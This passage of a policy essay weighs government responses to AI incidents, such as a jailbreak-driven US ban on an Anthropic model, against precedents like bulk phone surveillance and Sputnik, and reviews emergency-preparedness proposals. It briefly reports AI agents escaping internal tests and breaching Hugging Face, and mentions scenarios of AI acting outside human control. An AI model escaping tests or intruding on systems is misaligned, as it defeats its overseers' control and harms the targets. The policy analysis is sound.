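The strongest argument for the order is that it gave the government time to strengthen its own security. An official said the model had to stay locked until that was done, which might take a few weeks. That timing is consistent with the June 2 executive order, which had given agencies until July 2 to act on their cyber defences. But the government has not shown that it repaired anything important during those 18 days.

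Anthropic made one change, adding a classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, a problem that continued after the ban ended. On the public evidence, the order was disproportionate. Classified evidence of a more dangerous jailbreak, or of foreign spies using the models, could change that judgment.

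### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

The government handled GPT-5.6 more gently. It asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. OpenAI agreed, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that he did not want to release models this way in the long term. The limited preview began on June 26, and the public launch followed on July 9 after more government tests.

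This request was a response to the model's abilities, and perhaps to the memory of Fable, rather than to an incident. The delay lasted about two weeks, and nobody lost a product they were already using. It was therefore much less disruptive than the Fable order, and might have been proportionate even if the tests had only a small chance of finding something serious. Outsiders can't tell what the tests found.

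The legal basis was OpenAI's agreement. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Critics find that hard to believe so soon after the Fable order. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a programme is not really voluntary if the government punishes companies that refuse its requests. The Center is a left-leaning think tank that often opposes Trump, but Kessler gave its argument some support. He told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the procedure in the June order.

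That procedure is still largely secret. The administration finished its framework by early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the administration then showed the framework to a group of companies but declined to publish it. Fortune (2026) noted that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, or which "trusted partners" would get them early. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) listed the remaining unknowns in *The Many Open Questions*.

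The secrecy makes abuse easier. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president who, before an election, names his own party as a trusted partner but not the other party. There is no evidence that this has happened. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing detailed hacking tests could help attackers. But the government could keep the tests secret and still publish who decides, how long a review may take and how a company can appeal.

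The framework also seems poorly matched to the danger. According to Axios, it covers only closed models, which users reach through the developer's own service. A developer can switch one off in an evening, as Anthropic did, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Starting with closed models makes some sense, because the best of them are more capable than downloadable ones. But a review meant to keep hacking tools from criminals will achieve less if it excludes the models that criminals can run without supervision.

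### The summer's agent incidents

The Hugging Face breach in July and the escapes by Anthropic's and Meta's agents, which became public later, seem at least as alarming as the Fable jailbreak, because AI systems carried out real intrusions that no human had planned. But no government is publicly known to have responded with an order like the one against Anthropic.

| Event | Known harm | Federal response | Legal basis | How quickly | Reversed? |
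|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos announced | None | Voluntary 30-day review | Executive order | About two months | No |
| Fable 5 jailbreak | None | Export controls, leading to full withdrawal | Export-control law, disputed | About a day | Yes, after 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 ready for release | None | Request for a limited release | Company's consent | Before release | Yes, after about two weeks |
| Hugging Face breach | Minor | No comparable order known | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |

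Congress moved faster than the administration, at least on paper, with the House's "kill switch" bill. But in September Trump defended light regulation.

The responses differed partly because Fable was a public product, which the government could stop with a letter. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in an internal test, and the breach was over before the public heard about it. Officials could have ordered new rules for such tests, but that would have taken longer and looked less decisive.

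The news also reached the government in different ways. Jassy, the head of one of the world's largest companies, described the Fable jailbreak to a cabinet secretary while the developer was insisting it was harmless. After the July breach, OpenAI admitted what its models had done. Coleman (2026), in *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)*, noted that OpenAI and other companies were still releasing information weeks later, and thought the slow release might explain why the public had not been more alarmed.

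Officials preferred requests and private agreements after June, perhaps also because they had faced a lawsuit, angry allies and questions from both parties that month. This explanation is conjecture.

These reasons have little to do with how dangerous the two events were. If that is right, the size of the government's response depended more on who raised the alarm and what officials could easily switch off. This supports the idea that governments usually do little about AI incidents but occasionally do something extreme. It gives less support to the view that they respond strongly when an incident reveals a large danger, because the incident that revealed more danger drew the weaker response.

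It is harder to judge whether the government did too little in the summer. The damage was small, so a ban on AI agents would probably have been disproportionate. A duty to report escapes promptly would be far less burdensome, and might be worthwhile even if it prevented only one serious breach in several years. The public doesn't know how close any of the agents came to doing major harm, which is the most important information for applying the cost test.

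### Cases outside the United States

The deadliest event to prompt a government demand on an AI company was the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June for violent content, but had not told the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. When the press revealed this, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company's representatives to Ottawa. OpenAI then promised to report more users to the police. The government relied on public pressure and the possibility of a new law, and did not restrict ChatGPT.

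Compared with eight deaths, this looks restrained. But demands to report users can grow into large-scale surveillance, and even an accurate system would mostly report innocent people. Suppose that a chatbot has 500 million users, and that 100 of them reveal a plan to attack someone. A system that flags 90 percent of those users and only one in 10,000 of the others would produce:

Reports about real attackers: 100 × 0.90 = 90

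Reports about everyone else: about 500,000,000 × 0.0001 = 50,000

Only about one report in 560 would concern a real attacker. If the reports let police prevent nine attacks that would each have killed two people, the benefit would be $270 million, at $15 million per life. The scheme would then be proportionate if handling each report cost less than about $5,400. A brief check by a trained officer would probably cost less than that, but a police raid, or an arrest that led to an innocent person losing their job, could easily cost more.

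Canada's demand was therefore probably proportionate if it produced careful reports of the most serious cases. It would become disproportionate if fear of blame led companies to report every angry or disturbed user. To judge this, outsiders would need to know how many people OpenAI reports and what the police do with those reports.

In an earlier case, Italy forced a chatbot offline. In March 2023 a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Eleven days later the Italian data protection authority announced that it had ordered OpenAI, under European privacy law, to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy. The authority had other complaints, including the lack of an age check. It listed the changes that would end the restriction, and OpenAI restored the service after about four weeks.

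Blocking a whole country's access was a severe response to a fault that users had not caused and OpenAI had already fixed. But the ban addressed continuing privacy problems as well as the leak, and there is no reliable estimate of the harm it prevented. The authority's procedure was better than the American one in June 2026 because OpenAI and the public could see what the company had to do to get the ban lifted.

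### Whether anyone provoked a government on purpose

None of these cases shows a deliberate provocation. A software fault exposed the ChatGPT data, the July breach began in a company's own test, and there is no evidence that the killer in Tumbler Ridge wanted new rules for chatbots.

Suspicion has focused on Amazon's role in the Fable case because its warning greatly harmed an AI competitor. But Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had told the company about the jailbreak first. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected export controls to follow. Axios did not name the other companies that called officials. A rival among them could have profited from exaggerating the danger, but nobody has produced evidence that one did.

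The case is still relevant to provocation because the government took a drastic step without an attack, and Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence. Someone who wanted to harm an AI company, or the American AI industry, might conclude that an alarming claim from a trusted source would be enough to provoke a similar response. In June, officials decided in about a day that such a claim justified withdrawing a model from all its users.

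## What overreaction costs, and whether it fades

The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days. If most hasty responses ended that quickly, governments could tolerate a few mistakes, and the risk of overreaction would be a weaker argument against acting. But government responses to AI are too recent for us to know which will last. Three older responses have run long enough to judge: the bulk collection of American telephone records, the wars and security spending that followed September 11, and the American reaction to the Soviet satellite Sputnik.

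### Collecting everyone's telephone records

Soon after the September 11 attacks, the National Security Agency (NSA) began collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. At first it relied on secret authorisations that President Bush renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which considers surveillance requests in secret, approved the programme under section 215 of the Patriot Act, a law Congress had passed weeks after the attacks. Most Americans learned of the programme only in June 2013, when the Guardian published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

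The NSA received nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies. These gave the two numbers, the date and the length of each call, but not what anyone said, and the NSA kept them for five years. To search them, an analyst needed a starting number that one of 22 designated officials had reason to link to terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with that one, every number in contact with those, and so on for a third round. If each telephone had been in contact with 100 others, and none overlapped, a single suspect would lead to:

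100 + 10,000 + 1,000,000 = 1,010,100 numbers

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent bipartisan agency, later examined whether the telephone records programme had helped. Its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The government had cited 12 cases as successes. One was Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot to bomb the New York subway, which investigators had discovered by monitoring email. The telephone records gave them one new number, which belonged to a conspirator the FBI already knew about. In five other cases, the records only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection.

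The best of the 12 cases was that of Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego man convicted of sending money to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab. An NSA tip led the FBI to reopen an investigation of him. But Moalin was not planning an attack, and his number had already come up in other FBI inquiries.

Officials also argued that the programme could have exposed Khalid al-Mihdhar, a September 11 hijacker who called an al-Qaida safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The Board replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked telephone companies only for records of calls to that number. The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States but had not told the FBI.

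The Board concluded that the programme was illegal as well as nearly useless. Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting everyone's records before any investigation began. Two of the Board's five members disagreed with that conclusion and with the recommendation to end the programme. Two federal appeals courts also held that the programme was probably illegal, according to the digital-rights group EFF.

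Congress had given section 215 a sunset clause, which ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. According to *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021), the original date was the end of 2005, and Congress had extended it at least six times by 2011. Renewal became much harder after Snowden's leak. The power lapsed on June 1, 2015, and the next day Congress restored it in a narrower form that left the bulk records with the telephone companies. Bulk collection had lasted about 14 years, and the leak did more to end it than the sunset clause had done in the 12 years before the leak.

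The NSA stopped using the narrower programme. It had cost more than $100 million over three years and kept producing faulty data, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found in a later report.

Some officials defended bulk collection as insurance that might be valuable even if it had not yet proved useful. Their argument was reasonable if only the money spent is counted. Suppose the original programme cost about $33 million a year, as its successor did, and that it might help to stop an attack on the scale of September 11, with a loss of $200 billion. Reducing the yearly chance of such an attack by less than 0.02 percentage points would then be enough to cover the programme's cost. But if 300 million Americans each valued their lost privacy at $10 a year, the yearly cost would rise to about $3 billion, and the required reduction would rise to 1.5 percentage points.

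The programme is unlikely to have achieved that reduction, since it gave no warning of the subway plot, the failed bombing of an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed Times Square car bomb. The reduction also has to be in addition to what ordinary requests for records would achieve, and the Board's case reviews suggest the programme added very little. On the public evidence, the response was disproportionate, although most of the harm it did has no market price.

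### The bill for the wars

The wars after September 11 did far more harm. Crawford (2021), in *The U.S. Budgetary Costs of the Post-9/11 Wars*, calculated that the US government had spent or requested about $5.8 trillion in reaction to the attacks, including spending in the war zones, homeland security against terrorism and interest on war borrowing. Veterans' care until 2050 brings the total to $8 trillion. The Costs of War project, which Crawford co-founded, estimated that the wars had directly killed between 897,000 and 929,000 people, according to a 2021 announcement republished by YubaNet.

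If an attack on the scale of September 11 costs $200 billion, the $8 trillion would have had to prevent 40 such attacks over the two decades to pass Mueller and Stewart's break-even test. Almost 3,000 people died on September 11, so the response would have had to prevent about 300 attacks of that size to save as many people as the wars killed.

Both totals are arguably too high. A dollar spent on veterans' care in 2050 should count for less than a dollar spent today. Spreading the $2.2 trillion for future care evenly over 29 years and discounting it at 3 percent a year reduces it to about $1.5 trillion, and the total that includes it to $7.3 trillion. Some of the security spending in the other total might have happened without the attacks.

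The deaths are harder to attribute. An earlier count by the project, published by Brown University (2019), put the total between 770,000 and 801,000, including some 312,000 civilians and more than 250,000 opposition fighters. Insurgents killed many of those civilians, and some of the countries involved might have had civil wars anyway. But the count includes only direct deaths, not people who died because a war had destroyed their hospital or water supply. Crawford thinks it is probably a vast undercount.

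Even if half of the money and nine tenths of the deaths should not count, as critics argue, the response would have had to prevent 20 attacks on the scale of September 11 to justify the money, and about 30 to offset the deaths. It is hard to believe that al-Qaida could have carried out so many. A better defence is that the total combines very different decisions, so someone can condemn most of the spending and still defend some of it. The invasion of Afghanistan at least attacked the group responsible for September 11, while Iraq had no part in the attacks.

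Mueller and Stewart's break-even figures for homeland security are also open to objection because they don't account for people who would pay extra to avoid a single catastrophe. If voters were willing to pay three times the expected loss, the break-even point for attacks on the scale of September 11 would fall from nearly one a year to about one every three and a half years. The break-even point for small attacks would still be more than 550 a year, so the objection mainly supports measures against the worst attacks.

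Much of a war's cost remains after the war ends. A legislature can quickly repeal a surveillance law, but it can't undo a war's debts or deaths that way. Boston University's *New Research from Costs of War Project Finds Post-9/11 Wars Have Cost* explains that the project counts both what the government has spent and what it is obliged to spend, and care for veterans alone will continue for decades.

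### Sputnik and the missile gap

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. It weighed about 84 kilograms and did little except transmit radio beeps. It harmed nobody and was not meant as an attack. The rocket that launched it alarmed Americans because it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

Specialists already knew this, because the Soviet Union had announced a successful test of the rocket that August. The American admiral in charge of naval research dismissed the satellite as "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch". The public was more alarmed, and many people concluded that the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in science and would soon have a large force of long-range missiles.

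Americans were right that the Soviet rocket worked, but they overestimated the size of the Soviet missile force. In August 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 a year or two later. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". By September 1961, after spy satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, the estimate was between 10 and 25 launchers, fewer than the United States had.

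Sputnik had shown that Soviet engineers could build one such rocket, but a single launch was little evidence of how many the factories would build. Khrushchev's bluff resembles the case of a weak group trying to look strong, and it probably hurt his own country by giving the Americans a reason to build faster.

The response to Sputnik did a lot of good. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the research agency ARPA, which later paid for the network that grew into the internet. Congress put large sums into education, and by 1959 the budget of the National Science Foundation was about three times its level before Sputnik. In 1945 the engineer Vannevar Bush had proposed a first-year budget of $33.5 million for such a foundation, but it received only $3.5 million in its first full year. This is good evidence that a shock can lead a government to adopt a worthwhile policy that has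 been stalled for years.

The American missile build-up is harder to defend. It was justified by fear of a missile gap with the Soviet Union, and it continued after that fear turned out to be false. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters within weeks of taking office that there was no gap, yet the administration went on to build a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had more land-based long-range missiles than the United States, though it might have built many of them without the American build-up. Some strategists also think that large, well-protected forces on both sides made a first strike less tempting.

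### The ratchet effect

The economist Robert Higgs offered a general explanation for this kind of persistence, the ratchet effect, in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). In a crisis, a government takes on new powers and spends more. Afterwards it shrinks, but not to the size it would have been without the crisis, because new agencies defend their budgets, officials and courts treat the emergency measures as precedents, and the public gets used to them. In the next crisis, the government grows from this larger size.

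Judging whether an overreaction has faded requires a comparison with what would have happened without the attack. Suppose a monitoring agency with 100 employees would have grown to 110 in ten years. After an attack it expands to 300, and ten years later it has 180. It is still 70 people larger than it would have been, though someone who looks only at the fall from 300 will think the emergency is mostly over.

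American surveillance law offers some fair tests of whether emergency powers fade, because Congress gave several of them an end date. Section 215 of the Patriot Act is the best evidence against the claim that such powers never shrink. Bulk collection under it ended, and what remained of the power expired on March 15, 2020. Liu found that Congress had still not renewed it a year later. A transitional clause, however, let the government keep using it in investigations that had begun before the expiry.

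A more recent test is section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress passed in 2008 to let agencies collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025. The law expired on June 12, 2026, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court orders remain valid until they run out, and the court had reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March. Collection can therefore continue until March 17, 2027, according to a Brennan Center calculation cited in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

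After the law lapsed, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) found in July that legislators were in no rush to restore it, perhaps because nothing had stopped. By November, senior officials were asking Congress to bring it back, and some leading Democrats wanted to do so before the newly elected Congress took office (Sledge, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, 2026). Two Republican committee chairmen had already suggested that the administration draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

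The most intrusive use of the power has shrunk, however. The FBI searches the collected messages for Americans' communications without a warrant. It reported 119,383 such searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, a fall of 94 percent. Congress tightened the rules in 2024.

These cases support a weaker claim than Higgs's. Emergency powers tend to outlast the emergency, and they often survive their official end in some form, but legislators can cut them back, especially once the public knows what the government is doing. A power's survival also doesn't prove that it is harmful. The government says that more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information collected under section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), and nobody could have made a similar claim about the telephone records. However, the figure comes from officials who want to keep the law, and it doesn't show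 how much they could have learned by other means.

Famous emergency powers are as biased a sample as famous provocations, and the Fable order is already a small counterexample.

### Monitoring AI users and computing

After an AI-enabled attack, a government might demand the records of everyone who uses AI models to try to find the next attacker. No government has done this on the scale of the telephone programme, so the argument that it would be useless and long-lasting relies on an analogy with that programme, and parts of the analogy are stronger than others.

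Collecting chatbot records would probably harm privacy more than collecting telephone records did. A telephone record might show that someone called a clinic, whereas a chatbot's records could contain their symptoms and fears. The legal risk looks similar, since officials stretched section 215 to cover something its text hardly described, much as the Commerce Department later stretched export law to cover Fable.

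The comparison is weakest on usefulness. The telephone records collected under section 215 mostly repeated what the FBI could learn by asking about particular suspects. With AI, the first sign of an attack may be a pattern across many accounts that nobody has reason to suspect, and finding it requires looking at all of them. But AI companies can already do that without a government archive of everyone's conversations. Anthropic, for example, found and banned hackers by examining activity on its own systems. Section 215 is therefore a reason to ask what a central archive would add to the companies' own searches and to targeted requests.

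Most of the Board's objections would not apply to a rule that made data centres report their biggest AI training runs, because it would affect few companies and reveal almost nothing about ordinary people. But the rule could come to cover more organisations without anyone voting to extend it. Suppose it applies to any training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing, that this amount costs $100 million today, and that the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the same amount would cost about $3 million, and the rule would apply to universities and small firms. Someone would have to keep raising the threshold for the rule to cover only the most capable models.

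### An arms race after an AI incident

Sputnik is a precedent for a government responding to an AI incident by racing a rival. If an AI system crippled an American port and officials blamed China, they might conclude that China was ahead in military AI, spend heavily to catch up and relax their own safety tests to save time. The missile gap, the mistaken American belief after Sputnik that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles, is evidence that a democracy can misjudge a rival and build weapons as a result. But it is only one case, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

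Two differences suggest that the mistake could be worse with AI. Nobody doubted who had launched Sputnik, but officials could blame the wrong country for a cyberattack and then race against a state that had done nothing. Intelligence agencies also dropped their estimate of a missile gap once satellites could count launchers. Satellites can photograph data centres but can't show what the models inside are able to do, so a false belief in an AI gap might last much longer. However, much AI work has civilian uses, so a race might also bring benefits like those of the Sputnik years.

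There is some direct evidence about how fighting affects military AI. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that researchers focus too much on war between great powers, and that smaller conflicts matter because armies develop AI weapons in them, allies and armed groups copy those weapons, and rivals then feel they have to keep up.

The evidence that smaller wars speed the development and spread of these weapons is strong. In Ukraine, the Avengers system uses machine vision to scan drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. Russia's Lancet drones carry Nvidia computer modules that help them recognise targets in the last phase of flight. The war has cut development times from years to months. Lessons from Iranian-designed drones in Ukraine also informed weapons that Iran later passed to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

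It is much less certain that this makes a great-power war more likely, as Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge. If leaders think AI favours the attacker, they may want to strike first, and faster weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. Past arms races between established rivals were associated with a markedly higher probability of war, which is worrying for the United States and China. But cheap drones in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, which suggests that the technology may favour defenders. The political scientist Paul Scharre doubts that the competition is an arms race, because military spending on AI is far below spending in earlier arms races. And dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts never led to direct war between the superpowers.

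One of their models multiplies the yearly rate of great-power crises by the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and then by a factor for the instability that smaller conflicts add. They give no numbers, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If there is a 10 percent chance of a serious crisis each year and a 2 percent chance that it leads to war, the yearly risk of war is 0.2 percent. If smaller conflicts raise that by a quarter, it becomes 0.25 percent. For a war that would do $100 trillion of damage, the extra 0.05 percentage points add an expected loss of $50 billion a year. So an effect they call "possibly modest" could still outweigh the damage from most AI incidents.

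The paper is about wars, however, and a small AI incident is not a war. Such an incident would have this effect only if it started or prolonged fighting, or if rivals treated it as a demonstration of what AI weapons can do. The second could happen without any fighting, as it did with Sputnik, which created the same demand for weapons. That is again an inference from a 1957 satellite launch, and no one has yet traced a military build-up to an AI incident.

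## Rules that could make a government harder to provoke

A small attack leads to an overreaction in four steps: it does visible damage, officials decide who is to blame, they choose a response in a hurry, and the response outlasts the emergency. Most proposals for making governments harder to provoke try to disrupt one of these steps. No government has tested these proposals against a deliberate AI-enabled provocation, so the evidence comes from other emergencies.

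### Plans and thresholds agreed in advance

The officials who acted against Fable in June 2026 had no plan and had to improvise. A plan written in advance would have let them consult decisions they had made while calm.

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied how the US government would cope if an AI system escaped human control, a foreign actor stole a powerful model, or users bypassed a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. They recommended a written plan for each kind of emergency, with "triggers" that would activate it, and regular drills to test it. They also recommended placing inspectors inside AI companies, as in nuclear plants, and dividing duties clearly between agencies. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a similar framework for the period after an AI system has started operating outside human control, when most prevention work no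 longer helps.

The triggers for emergency powers are hard to write. In November 2026 California published recommendations that included a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and three members of Congress outlined a bill with emergency authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* points out that the published summaries don't specify what evidence would meet either standard. It suggests using observable events, such as a model acting outside its test environment, and naming in advance who decides. Even simple definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, but *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

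Attackers can also use a published threshold to plan their attacks. Suppose a government announces that it will suspend all foreign AI services after any attack that cuts power to 500,000 homes. A group that wants the suspension then knows how much damage to do, and a hostile state that wants to avoid it can stop at 490,000. Keeping the number secret would make both calculations harder, but courts and voters could not check whether officials had followed the plan. A reasonable compromise is to publish who decides and which measures are available, but keep the exact figures confidential. Crossing the threshold should trigger an investigation and some temporary protection, but never automatic retaliation, so that a provocateur gains little by reaching it.

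A threshold based on damage can also miss an attack that does little damage but reveals a great danger. A good trigger would therefore depend partly on what the attacker seems able to do next.

### China's four phases

China already has a general framework for emergencies and has begun to apply it to AI. Its Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases, which officials have used for natural disasters, accidents and epidemics. In February 2025 a new national plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, TC260, a national standards committee, published guidelines that apply the four phases to generative AI and sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity.

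Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe this system and suggest measures for each phase:

| Phase | Aim | Suggested measures for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Make emergencies less likely and prepare for them | Safety measures tied to dangerous capabilities; direct channels between developers and officials |
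| Monitoring and early warning | Notice trouble early | Regular tests of models; checks for suspicious requests and for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Limit the harm | Repairs, restricted access to the model, reports to regulators |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Learn from what happened | Investigations that don't seek to punish; rehearsals of past incidents |

Zhang and colleagues' main proposal, which concerns the first two phases, is that the government require developers to adopt frontier safety policies. These policies commit a company to specific precautions if tests show its model has become dangerously capable. The researchers accept that the policies work best against dangers people can foresee and measure, and that they work only if companies keep their word. They cite a survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published the results of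 their risk tests. They also note that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

In early 2026, OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments. Regulators warned that it might misread instructions and delete emails or important data, and they restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies rather than banning it nationwide. This gives some idea of how Chinese officials respond to AI risks. But nobody had attacked China, so it is little evidence of what the government would do if it blamed a foreign AI system for a blackout.

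The framework could help officials avoid improvising, but none of the measures that Zhang and colleagues list would require them to establish who was responsible before acting, or to weigh a restriction's benefits against its drawbacks. Without those checks, a well-rehearsed plan might only speed up an overreaction.

### How sure to be before retaliating

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, hackers broke into American military computers. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the hackers turned out to be two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had helped them.

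A rule that sets a required level of confidence would break the step between suspicion and punishment. The right level depends on the response. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, B the benefit of punishing a guilty suspect, and H the harm of punishing an innocent one. Retaliation is worthwhile only if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H ÷ (B + H)

Suppose a military strike would do $10 billion of good if aimed at the right country and $90 billion of harm if aimed at the wrong one. The government should be at least 90 percent sure it has the right country before it strikes. For sanctions that would be worth $3 billion if right and cost $3 billion if wrong, 50 percent is enough. Blocking a suspect's accounts might be worth $5 billion if right and cost $1 billion if wrong, so officials could do it when they are only about 17 percent sure.

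An attacker can exploit such a rule by planting evidence. In 2018 hackers disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with malware containing false clues that pointed to North Korea. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Planted clues are especially dangerous when several agencies rely on them. Suppose a government initially thinks its suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and two agencies each report evidence that is five times as likely to appear if the suspect is guilty than if it is innocent. If their evidence is independent, the odds of guilt are 25 to 1, a probability of about 96 percent, which is enough for a strike. If both agencies relied on the same record, the odds are only 5 to 1, or about 83 percent, and lower still if someone might have forged it. The rule should therefore require evidence from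 separate sources and make someone responsible for arguing that the evidence is fake.

Waiting to identify the attacker can be dangerous, because an AI agent might reach dozens of power companies before investigators agree on who sent it. But a government can disconnect a network or repair a flaw without knowing who is attacking, and the players in RAND's exercise looked for such measures. A rule requiring confidence about who is responsible should therefore apply to punishment, not defence. This distinction fails when the only way to stop an attack is to destroy computers in another country, so the government needs a separate rule for that case, with a lower confidence threshold.

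Restraint can also look like weakness. A rival that knows about the 90 percent rule could work through criminals and try to keep suspicion at 70 percent indefinitely. Milder penalties that require less certainty would partly solve this, as would a credible promise to punish the culprit later. But the charges over the Olympic attack came more than two years after it, against officers American courts could not reach, so they were probably a weak deterrent.

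A government might find it easier to hold back after an attack if it had already publicly adopted a rule requiring it to wait. In Bueno de Mesquita and Dickson's model, people learn little about a government's motives from an action it had to take. If the same is true of restraint, a leader who waits because the law requires it should look less timid than one who chooses to wait. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI incidents.

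### An independent investigator

After an AI incident, the people who know most about it often have a reason to mislead. The developer wants to look careful, its competitors may want it to look reckless, and officials may already have a policy in mind. An independent investigator would make it harder for any of them to get their version accepted before the facts are established.

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes how an investigator could get information. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a case for why the model does not threaten national security. Anything that later weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then demand the information it needed to investigate and order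 other developers to improve their security too.

Some deadlines for reporting AI incidents already exist. California gives large developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and from January 2027 New York will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Union's voluntary code gives companies two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report serious cybersecurity breaches. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should encourage companies to be candid.

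Speed is the main difficulty for an investigator. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) calls for a bipartisan commission to work out the government's role in AI, and cites the 9/11 Commission as a precedent. The 9/11 Commission found no evidence that Iraq had worked with al-Qaida on attacks against the United States, but it published its report in July 2004, 16 months after the invasion of Iraq. To prevent an overreaction, an investigator would have to publish provisional findings within days and correct them later.

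A government can also get rid of an investigator. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts, while they were investigating Chinese intrusions at American telephone companies. Fixed terms and a separate budget would make investigators harder to remove. They also need direct access to companies' systems, because a reviewer who sees only what a developer selects can't be fully independent.

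### Sunset clauses and votes

Time limits address the last step, in which a government keeps a power after the emergency has ended. Under the National Emergencies Act, an American president can declare an emergency alone and renew it every year. Congress can pass a resolution to end it, but the president can veto the resolution, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers. A president can therefore keep renewing an emergency indefinitely even if 55 percent of legislators oppose it.

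The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would reverse that default by ending an emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to approve it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reports that House and Senate committees approved the bill in December 2024 with only one vote against. Nobody had reintroduced the bill in the next Congress when the foundation, which campaigns for limited government, wrote the article.

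During the COVID-19 pandemic, American governors ruled by emergency order for months. In 2021 legislators in 45 states proposed more than 300 measures to limit such powers, according to Reason magazine's *The Lockdown Showdown* (2022). Meryl Justin Chertoff of Georgetown Law School, quoted in the article, compares the problem to an illness that changes from acute to chronic. In her view, a crisis at some point no longer needs decisive action by one person, and the legislature should take over.

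Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, thinks many of these reforms went too far. He calls them "structural disablements" because they paralyse a governor in a crisis without making the office more accountable. He counts sixteen states that shifted emergency powers to their legislatures. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster orders expire after 30 days unless the legislature extends them. This limit could be dangerous if an attack has made it hard for legislators to meet, or if they are deadlocked while people still need help.

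Time limits also don't prevent a hasty first decision. The Fable order lasted 18 days, so a 30-day limit would have made no difference to it. Section 215 had a time limit, but Congress kept extending it while the NSA was collecting everyone's telephone records, because legislators tend to renew a power when they are afraid or don't know how officials are using it. An attacker could time a second small attack for the week before a renewal vote. A better rule would combine a short first period with a published report on what the power had achieved, and require a larger majority for each renewal.

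### Whether to narrow or widen emergency powers

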